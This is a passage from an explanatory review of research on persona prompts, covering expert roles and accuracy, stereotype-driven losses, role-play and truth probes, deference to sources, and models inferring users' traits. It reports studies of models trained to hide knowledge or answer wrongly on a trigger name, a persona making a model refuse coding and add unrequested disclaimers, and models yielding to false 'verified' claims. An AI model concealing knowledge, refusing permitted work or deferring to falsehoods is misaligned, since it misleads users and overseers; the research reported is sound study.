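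Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, included the missing condition, a prompt with no role. They tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest mostly social roles such as mother or friend, on nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered 2,410 MMLU questions across 26 subjects. None of the roles significantly improved accuracy over the prompt with no role. Most made no significant difference and some lowered accuracy, while two of the Qwen2.5 models showed no significant change with any role. Roles that matched the question's subject did beat other roles, as in the earlier experiment, but only slightly. *Playing Pretend: Expert personas don't improve factual accuracy*, a December 2025 report by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School, reached a similar conclusion.

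Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but chance alone could produce a large gain this way. If each role had an independent 1% chance of turning a wrong answer into a right one, at least one role would do so on about 80% of the questions the model gets wrong. Methods that chose a role without knowing the answer often did no better than choosing at random.

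### Why an expert role may have little to add

One explanation is that an assistant already answers as an expert unless something in the prompt suggests otherwise. On the forum, experts were right 90% of the time and novices 50%, and only 20% of authors were experts. Suppose post-training has raised the probability that the speaker is an expert to 95%. With no persona prompt, the expected accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 88.0%.

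Adding a cue that is five times as likely to come from an expert as from a non-expert raises the odds that the author is an expert from 19:1 to 95:1. That makes an expert author 99% likely, but accuracy rises only to 89.6%.

| Cue | Forum author (20% expert) | Assistant (95% expert) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 88.0% |
| Five times likelier from an expert | 72% | 89.6% |
| Five times likelier from a novice | 52% | 81.7% |

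The same cue adds 14 points on the forum but less than two for the assistant. It can't raise accuracy above what the model achieves when writing as an expert, which may be far below a perfect score. On harder questions, where experts are right 60% of the time and novices 40%, the cue would raise accuracy from 59.0% to 59.8%. A low score without a persona prompt therefore doesn't show that a persona prompt could raise it.

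Such small gains are also hard to detect. According to the sample-size formula from the Copilot experiment, detecting a rise from 88.0% to 89.6% would take about 6,200 independent answers per condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same questions. The null results can't rule out a benefit this small.

Nobody has measured the 95%, and an assistant may not treat an instruction as evidence in this way. But we can test the calculation's prediction that a cue suggesting a novice lowers accuracy much more than an expert cue raises it (about six points versus less than two in the table).

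### Identities that lower the score

In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) found large losses of this kind. They gave four models 19 identities covering race, religion, gender, disability and politics, and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects such as maths, law and medicine. When ChatGPT-3.5 answered as a physically disabled person or a religious person, its accuracy was at least 35% lower, in relative terms, than when it answered as "a human". Answering as a human was not significantly different from having no persona prompt, and answering as a man, a woman or a Caucasian person did not significantly lower the score either.

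The identities have no bearing on the questions, so the losses reflect stereotypes in the model. Many of the errors were refusals, including 58% of those under the physically disabled persona, where the model often claimed that a disabled person couldn't do the maths. But large gaps remained when Gupta and colleagues compared two identities using only the questions that the model had answered under both. On college maths, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter.

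The wording probably made the losses worse. One of the study's three instructions was that the model's responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". Zheng and colleagues wrote only "You are a" followed by the role, which may partly explain why most of their roles had so little effect. The losses also varied by model, but even GPT-4-Turbo, the least affected of the four, showed a significant loss for 42% of the identities.

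Telling ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes barely helped, but adding a relevant profession to the identity did, as in "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. The calculation gives one possible reason. If an identity lowers the odds that the author is an expert from 19:1 to 19:20, accuracy falls to 69.5%, and the same fivefold expert cue then raises it to 83.0%. An expert role can help much more when something else in the prompt has led the model to play a novice.

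A language model can also perform worse because it plays its assigned role well. Salewski and colleagues had ChatGPT describe car models without naming them, then had an image classifier match photographs to the descriptions. The classifier chose the right car about 4% of the time when ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old and 54.9% of the time when it wrote as a 20-year-old.

### What expert roles do change

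Multiple-choice tests don't measure most of what a role does to a reply. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields. They compared its replies with no role, a general expert role, and a more detailed role that software chose from a list of 38. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the replies out of five.

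| Score out of five | No role | General expert | Role chosen for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Average of all criteria, advice questions | 4.38 | 4.39 | 4.40 |
| Average of all criteria, explanation questions | 4.44 | 4.33 | 4.32 |

The roles made answers deeper but less clear, with little effect on accuracy. A reader asking for advice about three days of chest pain could value a doctor's caution, but when the question is how interest rates bring down inflation, the added terminology and caveats mostly get in the way. The gain on advice questions is tiny, though, and the judge may have given credit for sounding like an expert.

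In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tasks from real conversations in which a user had assigned a role. They compared responses to the same task with and without the role, and added requirements that a program could check, such as a word count. In one task, the user wanted Python examples for detecting sepsis in patients with brain injuries, in exactly eight sentences. Adding "as a data scientist" led the model to discuss suitable methods for unbalanced data and to warn that large amounts of fluid can be dangerous for these patients.

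Expert roles raised expert depth by 18 to 20 points on a 100-point scale in the four Qwen3.5 models and by about 8 in GPT-5.4, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6. It is unclear whether the roles made the content more correct, because the direction of the effect depended on which model judged it. The roles much more clearly made the models worse at following instructions, as the share of replies that met all the checkable requirements fell by 17 to 30 points in every model. An expert role may therefore do more harm than good for a user who needs valid JSON or a fixed number of sentences.

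### The librarian who refused to code

Code gives a more objective measure of correctness than a judge's score. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) wrote a multi-paragraph biography for each of three characters: a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian. None of the biographies included instructions on how to write code. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 12 programming tasks five times with each biography and five times without one, for 480 replies in total.

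| Persona | Opus 4.8: tests passed | Opus 4.8: characters per reply | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: characters per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 3,472 | 97% | 1,569 |
| Thorough engineer | 87% | 4,026 | 96% | 1,516 |
| Minimalist engineer | 90% | 2,427 | 96% | 1,180 |
| Librarian | 67% | 2,794 | 95% | 1,429 |

Neither engineer persona scored higher than no persona, but the tasks left little room for improvement. Even perfect code would have raised GPT-5.5's score by only three points and Opus's by eight. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether an engineer persona would help on harder tasks. The personas did change how much the models wrote. The minimalist's biography said that his code was usually shorter than his teammates', so the models may have been following that hint.

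The librarian's biography contained no such hint about code. Opus nevertheless included a disclaimer in 55 of its 60 replies, typically that it was a librarian and not a software developer, and wrote no code in 12. GPT-5.5 wrote code without a disclaimer in all 59 of its complete replies. Opus's 12 replies without code scored zero. If they had scored the usual 92%, Opus's average would have been about 86%, so refusals account for roughly three quarters of the fall from 92% to 67%.

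Salomon and colleagues decided how to count disclaimers only after reading the replies, and they tested only one librarian persona. In their planned analysis, the models showed a highly significant difference in how the personas affected correctness. That difference was no longer significant when they allowed for the personas' effects to vary across the 12 tasks (p = 0.12), although the difference in reply length was. So Opus clearly played the librarian more than GPT-5.5 did, but how much this would reduce its correctness on other tasks is uncertain.

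### Choosing a character and being able to play it

Opus's low score as a librarian doesn't mean that it had lost the ability to program. A persona prompt can affect which character a model plays, but how well it plays that character also depends on what it can do. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R²A*, call these two parts selection and realization, and combine them in a formula:

P(reply | task, prompt) = ∫ q(z | task, prompt) × P(reply | task, z) dz

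Here *z* is the version of a persona that the model adopts for the task. The first factor, *q*, is the probability that the model adopts a given version (selection). The second is the probability of each reply once the model has adopted that version (realization). The formula has the same form as the one for an ideal predictor, except that personas replace authors and an integral replaces the sum because *z* varies continuously.

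A model can perform below its best because it adopts an unsuitable persona or because it performs a suitable one badly. In the example with the assistant, always adopting the expert persona would raise accuracy from 88% to 90%. If training instead raised the expert's own accuracy from 90% to 95%, the assistant would reach 92.8% without playing the expert any more often.

Under this framework, a persona prompt changes only selection, so it can't supply an ability that the model lacks. Consistent with this, Salewski and colleagues found that in subjects where Vicuna-13B did little better than guessing, prompting it to act as an expert in the subject gave no clear advantage. By contrast, the chess network that blundered when given a low rating had the information to find the better move but played like a novice.

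Zhang and colleagues tested one persona, a "seasoned professional" accountable for the final outcome, on Qwen3-8B. The persona improved results on six tests and worsened them on the other six. The model asked for missing information more often when it needed to (82% of the time, up from 71%), but it answered directly less often when it already had enough information (54%, down from 73%). The prompt made the model intervene more in general, but didn't make it much better at judging when to do so.

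They then tried 165 versions of the prompt, most of which improved one kind of success but reduced the other. After two stages of training, a version of the model with no persona prompt intervened correctly in 75% of the cases that called for it and correctly did nothing in 82% of the rest. No version of the prompt achieved this combination, so better wording seems unlikely to be enough. But the training could have improved both selection and realization, and since we can't observe *z* directly, we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

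### Other reasons a role can change a score

A persona prompt also changes the text in ways unrelated to expertise. The most obvious possibility is that it makes replies longer, which leaves more room for detail and may lead judges to favour them. Ji and colleagues compared replies of similar length and also adjusted for length statistically. The gain in expert depth remained, but an apparent rise in unsupported details, such as invented statistics, disappeared, so that rise probably came from writing more. On code, the thorough engineer persona made Opus's replies 16% longer without improving them.

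A persona can raise or lower a model's score by changing the format of its answers. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) gives the example of a request for an email asking a supervisor for feedback. With a writing persona, the model added a subject line and listed the points it wanted feedback on, and a judge's score rose from 7 to 9 out of 10. But on MMLU, the shortest expert personas lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and the longest lowered it to 66.3%.

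Hu and colleagues attribute the MMLU result to worse recall of facts, but some of their figures may reflect a problem with answer format. With expert roles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Worse recall shouldn't push a model below chance, so it seems more likely that many of its replies were in a form that the scoring didn't accept.

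An expert role could also raise accuracy by making the model reason more. Hu and colleagues also tested two small models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. Every role they tried improved these models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, and the matching expert was no better than a random role. They suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers more of the reasoning the models had learned. The benefit would then come from the extra text, and a paragraph about something else might work just as well.

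The models in Salewski and colleagues' original experiment answered with a single letter, so neither answer length nor reasoning can explain the result. But "high school computer science expert" also names the question's subject. When the researchers used the standard MMLU instructions, which name the subject, accuracy rose for all the characters. The experts still ranked in the same order, so information about the subject probably explains only part of the gap.

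Zhang and colleagues' professional persona is a clearer example of a persona prompt that includes task information. The prompt contains four rules, one of which is to ask for missing information before starting work. That rule alone may have caused the increase in clarifying questions. Their formula can't separate the rule's effect from the persona's, because it assumes that the prompt affects the reply only through the choice of persona. Researchers could test this by comparing the full prompt with the four rules alone.

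### What to expect from a role, task detail and examples

A role is a reasonable way to ask for a professional's vocabulary, caution or depth, especially in a reply that gives advice, but a poor way to ask for correct facts. Roles can strongly affect behaviour learned in post-training. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a "safety monitor" role raised a model's refusal rate for attempts to get round its safeguards from 53.2% to 70.9%. But the effect depends on the model, as the librarian example shows, so it is worth running the same prompt without the role before keeping it. Anyone who needs a strict format should also check the output with a program. If the role has to include a personal identity irrelevant to the task, adding the relevant profession may limit the damage.

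Describing the task in detail is usually safer than calling the model an expert, because the model doesn't have to guess what an expert would do. Instead of "You are an expert pharmacologist", someone could write "Give the maximum daily dose for an adult, say how kidney disease changes it, and tell me if you are unsure." The detail has to be specific. Asking Copilot for a function "in a secure manner" didn't reduce the number of vulnerable programs. A rule should also state when it doesn't apply, since Zhang and colleagues' professional persona asked too many questions even though the prompt told it to proceed when it had enough information.

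Examples are most useful for showing what the reply should look like. Min and colleagues, cited by Salewski and colleagues, found that models did almost as well when the worked examples in the prompt had random answers, which suggests that the examples mainly show the model what kind of task it is doing. In coding tasks, a model may also copy the details. GPT-5.4, for example, included a safety check only if the code in its prompt had one. An example therefore needs the same checking as the finished work, including the parts that the prompt's writer didn't mean the model to imitate.

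## Do author cues change whether a model says what is true?

Accuracy scores measure how often a model is wrong, but not why. Suppose a model writes that people with blood type A are anxious perfectionists. The model may lack better information. Or it may be able to give the right answer but be continuing a text whose author believes in blood-type personalities. The speaker may also be deceiving the reader, but this is deception only if the model has the right answer and the false one serves to mislead someone who expects the truth.

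Changing the author cue can show whether a model gave a wrong answer because it lacked the right one or because it was writing in someone else's voice. If the model answers the same question correctly under the heading of a medical textbook, it had the right answer all along. Deception is harder to establish, because a model playing Charles Darwin and a model lying to its user may both have the right answer and write the wrong one. The difference is that the reader asked the first model to play a role.

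In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that suited a female user while denying, when asked, that it knew the user's gender. The best ways to get such secrets out involved writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue, which treats the conversation as a document to complete. Because the researchers trained the model to conceal what it knew, the experiment doesn't measure how often models do so without such training.

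### Truthful writers as a group

An ideal predictor repeats an author's false beliefs for the same reason that it repeats the author's misspellings. It is less obvious why a network would learn to tell true claims from false ones in general, since nobody labels the training text as true or false. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network does so by grouping authors. No author is right about everything, but authors who are usually right may share a formal style or agree on certain facts. A network that recognises the group can then use evidence from one subject in another, and predict that a writer who is right about vaccines will be right about the climate. Joshi and colleagues call these shared features a truthful persona, although they describe many authors rather than one.

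The first test of the idea used Alpaca, an early assistant model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be true from the model's internal activity as it read the question, with an F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and misses) of about 65%. When the probe used activity from the instruction that preceded every question, it did no better than guessing. With activity from the question itself, it beat guessing within five of the six largest topics, so it was not just picking out the subjects that Alpaca is bad at.

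This result is modest. The best probes were right about 70% of the time, but always predicting a false answer would have been right about 60% of the time, because Alpaca answered about 60% of the questions untruthfully. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have detected a false assumption in the question instead of anything about an author.

Next, they trained Alpaca on either true or false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which were about unrelated facts. As controls, they trained it on the same number of ordinary questions from two other collections, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table shows the share of truthful answers.

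| Training answers | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Another set of misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 38% | 21% | 49% |

The controls show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Learning related facts doesn't explain it either, because truthfulness also rose in categories that the researchers left out of training. But the model could have learned a habit that works on this test, such as denying the premise, since "no" is often the right answer. On the other set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it by 23. The evidence that a little training can make a model generally less truthful is therefore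 stronger than the evidence that it can make one generally more truthful.

Neither test shows that the grouping comes from the training text. To test whether it does, Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers only on equations, each labelled with its author. Every operator had two meanings, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false meaning is subtraction, a truthful author combines 3 and 2 to get 5, and an untruthful author gets 1. In one version of the data, some authors were truthful about every operator and others about none, with occasional exceptions. In the other, each author was truthful about a different mix of operators.

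The researchers then withheld one operator from the training equations of four authors. When the truthful authors formed a group, the network gave the true answer for the most truthful of the four and the false answer for the least truthful. The network trained without such a group gave erratic results. It usually gave the false answer for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. Both networks had seen true answers for every operator, so a network needs to see them from authors who resemble each other.

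The network with the groups also seemed to compute both answers before writing one. Just before it wrote an answer, probes could read the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever author the equation named. Comparable probes for an unrelated operation succeeded at most 48% and 25% of the time. This resembles the chess network that still represented the threat when it played a novice's blunder.

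The network learned which authors agree with one another. It can't have recognised truth itself, because the researchers chose the "true" meanings at random. Writers who consistently repeat the same conspiracy theories would also form a group, and a model would need other evidence to prefer one group over the other. The equations also named their authors, whereas a model reading web pages has to infer them.

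Later work suggests that a network can learn to separate true from false statements without author labels. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data where true statements tend to appear beside other true statements, and false beside false. Reliable and unreliable authors would leave that pattern in ordinary text. The transformer memorised individual facts within a few steps, but took much longer to learn to separate true from false statements, which improved its predictions of what came next.

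### Learning more from a reliable source

A source's reliability may also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned an open 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that gave famous people made-up aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random tags. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that agreed with every statement under one tag and contradicted every statement under the other.

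In a second round of training, the model saw only statements about new people, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had the reliable tag. Nothing in the second round rewarded this, and the tags had no meaning before the first round, so the model must have learned in the first round which tag to learn from.

The effect was small and appeared only in models with at least about a billion parameters. In one test, a brand-new tag did even better than the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. Perhaps the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable tag. When the better tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed that tag's false statements more than the other tag's true ones. These results all come from artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues noted that nobody had yet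 reproduced them with the text developers use to train real models.

### Models trained to be wrong on cue

If a network can have the right answer while writing the wrong one, the right one should be readable from its internal activity. To test this, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of eight existing models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 models. Every model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name Bob did. On addition problems, for instance, the error was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

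The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to detect either. To find out which, they tested the probes on prompts with Bob, where the two differ. In the middle layers, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer, even though the model went on to write Bob's. The best method scored 89% on a scale where 0% means tracking the truth no better than a probe trained on Bob's answers and 100% means doing as well as one trained on correct answers. It still scored 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. In later layers, some probes tracked the output instead, as we would expect if the network computes the correct answer first and replaces it near the end.

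This is good evidence that a network can work that way, but weaker evidence that ordinary models do. Mallen and colleagues made small changes to models that already had much of the relevant knowledge. The easiest way for such a model to imitate Bob may be to keep that knowledge and add a switch in the later layers that changes the answer. When the researchers let training change all of the model's parameters, the best method's score on the hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. A model that learned a misconception in pre-training may hold no correct answer for a probe to find. Ordinary text also rarely has a cue as clear as a name that always means a wrong answer.

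The name's role also varies between tasks. In the addition task, Bob answers the question, but some other tasks ask whether Bob *thinks* a certain city is the capital of its region. If Bob always picks the largest city, "yes" is a correct report of a false belief, like GPT-3's account of what Pat expected to see in the vacuum chamber.

### Playing Darwin

More recent experiments use characters that models learned about in pre-training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B play ten historical figures and five general types of person from the past. A model playing Darwin, for example, will assert that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. The researchers trained probes on plain true and false statements, then measured whether the probes placed such claims closer to the truth during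 role-play. On the probes' scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

Training Llama on 300 answers in character made it play the figure convincingly, but moved the period's false beliefs only 0.05 towards the truth. The researchers also presented one of these beliefs as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model stood by the claim 14% of the time, and when it retracted the claim, it often stayed in character. The rate was 65% for true claims the figure would have accepted and 0.5% for false claims the figure would have rejected, so the character had some effect on what the model would defend.

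A more intensive method, which also trains the model on the character's descriptions of itself, raised the 14% to 62% and the shift on the probe to 0.12. Training on harmful advice, which can change a model's character more broadly, shifted false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. The description "it is only playing a part" therefore fits a model with little training in the role better than one with a lot.

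The same reading from probes like these can mean different things at different points in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3's internal activity that separated correct from incorrect answers to basic questions. They then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an assistant comes to describe itself as a god with insight into chakras. On questions about that topic, the separation reversed, so that wrong answers looked factual, while on basic science it stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the reading went back and forth as the two sides took turns.

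The direction may therefore partly track what the current speaker would call true. Sturgeon and colleagues checked for a version of this problem and found that the direction separating beliefs the figure held from beliefs the figure rejected was almost unrelated to their truth direction. That makes their result more convincing, but the conversations in the two studies were very different. A probe showing that a model represents its own statement as false is useful evidence, but if the probe shows that the model represents the statement as true, the model may still give the right answer in another conversation.

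### When the prompt says who gave the answer

A prompt can also credit a claim to a source other than the writer, and that source's expertise is then legitimate evidence about the claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting facts from different sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals, and 11 of the 13 preferred both governments and newspapers to either kind of individual tested.

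*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) varied a source's expertise in finer steps by adding a line such as "A [persona] thinks the answer is [X]" to exam questions. On one medical test, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% of the questions correctly without the line. A wrong answer attributed to a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while the same answer attributed to a board-certified physician lowered it by 36. The physician's answer also made the model more confident.

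The comparison with no endorsement is less reliable for some of the other models. On maths questions, Qwen-2.5-14B scored 11 to 19 points higher when someone endorsed a wrong answer, so the extra line must have helped in some way unrelated to the advice. The researchers read the models' answers from the probabilities of the letters A to D, so reasoning models apparently had no chance to work through the problem first. This may be why they were no more resistant than the others.

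Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, included newer models and let the models write their answers freely. One note began "According to the verified source" and gave a wrong answer to a trivia question. It overturned 45–88% of correct answers in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, but had no such effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the five open models, a more tentative note had the smallest effect, so the note's wording matters, not just the presence of a suggested answer.

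Changing an answer can be good reasoning. Suppose a model gives answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B 20%, and a source that is right 95% of the time says B. The odds shift from 4 to 1 for A to 19 to 4 for B, which makes B 83% likely, so the model should switch. If the model had started out 99% sure of A, B would reach only 16%. The 95% is the weak point in this experiment, because anyone can type "verified" in a prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a related distinction, from the Learn2Discern benchmark, between misjudging how reliable a source is and failing to use a correct judgement.

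Kumar and Chopra also found that deferring to a source is partly separate from agreeing with the user. When they removed the direction in Qwen3.5's internal activity associated with a wrong answer from a source, agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 percentage points and agreement with wrong users fell by 17. Removing the corresponding direction for users lowered agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and agreement with wrong users by 42. Training a model not to flatter its user may therefore do little to stop it from accepting a false search result.

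### Why a rating can change when the correction doesn't

Naming an author can change a model's judgement of a text even where expertise is not in question. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 short statements on social and political topics, showing each statement under nine attributions and once with none. Without a named author, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of the model rating the statements and the model that wrote them. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6% overall and 24% on international politics.

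In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have rated how well the text suited its author instead of how good the argument was. These are ratings of opinions, though, so a lower score doesn't mean the model got a fact wrong.

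In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models answers that were either right or wrong. They presented the same answer as the model's own, as another assistant's, or without naming an author. Across 40 model versions, the average reliability rating was 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale with the "own" label than with the "other" label. Comparisons with the unnamed author suggest that about half of this gap came from lower ratings for answers attributed to the other assistant. But when asked to correct wrong answers, 34 versions corrected every one in the matched comparison, whichever label it had.

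A model's rating of an answer can shift by any amount, but its decision to keep or replace the answer changes only if its confidence crosses a threshold. Suppose the "own" label multiplies the model's odds that an answer is right by 1.5. If the model has solved the problem and gives a wrong answer a 2% chance of being right, the label raises that to 3%, which might increase the answer's rating slightly, but the model would still replace it. If the model is unsure and gives the wrong answer a 45% chance, the label raises that to 55%, and the model may keep it.

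Satla and Nagaraj leave open whether strong evidence overrides the label in this way or the label affects only the number the model reports. The models corrected every error, so their correction scores can't distinguish these explanations. Satla and Nagaraj also tested 60 public reasoning questions, on which models did make mistakes. For wrong answers in the main group of 18 versions, final accuracy differed by only 0.11 percentage points between the "own" and "other" labels, with an interval from −1.25 to 1.45. The ratings still differed by 0.10. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower with the "own" label than with no author named, so the label may not be completely harmless.

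These tiny effects are compatible with the large ones from "verified" sources. The label "another assistant wrote this" gives no assurance that the answer is right, and a model can check an answer to a reasoning problem by solving it again, whereas it has to recall the answer to a trivia question. A test that varied both the authority of the label and the difficulty of the question would show how much each contributes. Anyone who uses a model to choose between two close answers should hide who wrote them, since a shift of a tenth of a point can reverse their order.

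## What does a model infer about the person asking, and does its answer change?

Post-training determines most of an assistant's character, but not who will send the next request. A question about chest pain may come from a cardiologist or a frightened teenager, and a reply that suits one could be useless to the other. The network can already infer something about writers before post-training, and post-training reinforces this ability, since the people who judge its replies presumably prefer the ones that suit them.

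The formula for an ideal predictor extends to this case, with *u* standing for a possible type of asker:

P(reply | request) = Σ over *u* of P(*u* | request) × P(reply | request, *u*)

An assistant replies to the asker's text instead of continuing it, so it has no reason to repeat their spelling mistakes or false beliefs. It may have good reason to adapt to what they know and want. For example, it could use equations to explain gravity to a physics student and leave them out for an eight-year-old, but the facts should be the same in both replies.

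### What ordinary writing gives away

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine models to infer eight personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles, each with about 11 comments. In one example, someone mentions waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

The LessWrong essay *language models model us* reports a similar test of GPT-3.5, using about 300 words per person from essays on the dating site OKCupid. The baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer for the essay writers.

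| Attribute | GPT-4, Reddit profiles | GPT-3.5, dating essays | Baseline, dating essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 98% | 86% | 50% |
| Place of birth | 93% | – | – |
| Relationship status | 92% | – | – |
| Location | 86% | – | – |
| Ethnicity | – | 82% | 60% |
| Age | 78% | 66% | 53% |
| Occupation | 72% | – | – |
| Education | 68% | 79% | 56% |
| Income | 63% | – | – |
| Sexual orientation | – | 67% | 93% |

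The two columns of results aren't directly comparable. For example, the essay test only required judging whether a person was over 30, while the Reddit test required giving an age.

The Reddit figures also don't measure how much GPT-4 could infer about a typical user. The researchers labelled the profiles by reading them, and kept only the labels they were fairly sure of. That left 1,066 labels of a possible 4,160, so the test mostly covers attributes that a careful human reader could infer too. GPT-4 matched 85.5% of those labels. When a commercial tool removed place names and other identifying details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86% to about 55%, so much of the evidence must have been in clues the tool missed, like the hook turn.

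The dating essays have labels from the writers themselves, but people describe themselves unusually openly on a dating site. On student essays about set topics, GPT-3.5's accuracy on gender was about ten points lower, at 80%. For sexual orientation, it did much worse than always answering "straight" would have.

Current models are probably better at this overall. In the Reddit test, accuracy rose from 51% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 66% for the largest, and the best models of late 2026 can name some writers. But their inferences are still uneven. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's inferences from conversations earned high scores only 45% of the time for family composition and 67% for current residence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models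 misjudged authors' ages, but it used only three texts, all chosen because the style was unusual for the writer's age. A small model may also default to the same guess for most users. Llama 3.1 8B mostly guessed that users were white unless they had stated their race, according to work cited in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026).

### Changing the asker inside the network

These tests asked the models to guess. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open assistant model, infers such traits without being asked. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained linear probes to predict these traits from the assistant's internal activity. On conversations held out from training, the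 best probes were 94–98% accurate.

The probes were 96% accurate on users' education, even though GPT-4 often couldn't tell a user's education from the same conversations unless the text stated it. Artificial users probably made the task too easy. The probes may have learned how a language model portrays someone with little schooling, which may differ from how such people write.

Next, the researchers tested whether the traits affect the replies. They trained a second set of probes on the network's activity at the end of the user's last message, just before it replies. They then added the direction for a trait to the network's state as it wrote, much as Karvonen did with chess skill. For each trait, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They gave GPT-4 two replies to each question, written under opposite settings, and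 asked it to match each reply to its setting. It did so correctly for 93–100% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of the changes affected facts as well as tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When asked again in the same words, after the researchers had set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Recommending the cheaper connecting flights could be useful tailoring, but denying that direct flights exist is a factual error.

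Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that displays the model's estimates beside the chat and lets users change them. One of the 19 people who tried it asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives and got one for eight days after setting their status to low. Three participants got more detailed replies after setting their gender to male.

After six turns of conversation, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Always guessing "adult woman with a degree" would have been right at least 82% of the time, because all 19 participants had degrees, at least 17 were under 65, and 11 were women.

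The interventions show that these representations can change an answer, but they alter the network's internal state much more than an ordinary message might. In a more natural case from the user study, the model kept suggesting dresses to a man who hadn't mentioned his gender. The dashboard showed that the model had wrongly inferred that he was a woman, which was consistent with its suggestions.

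A newer model also seems to represent such traits. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the ages of 300 artificial authors from under 0.2% of a Qwen model's internal state. The estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age.

### The same meaning in a different dialect

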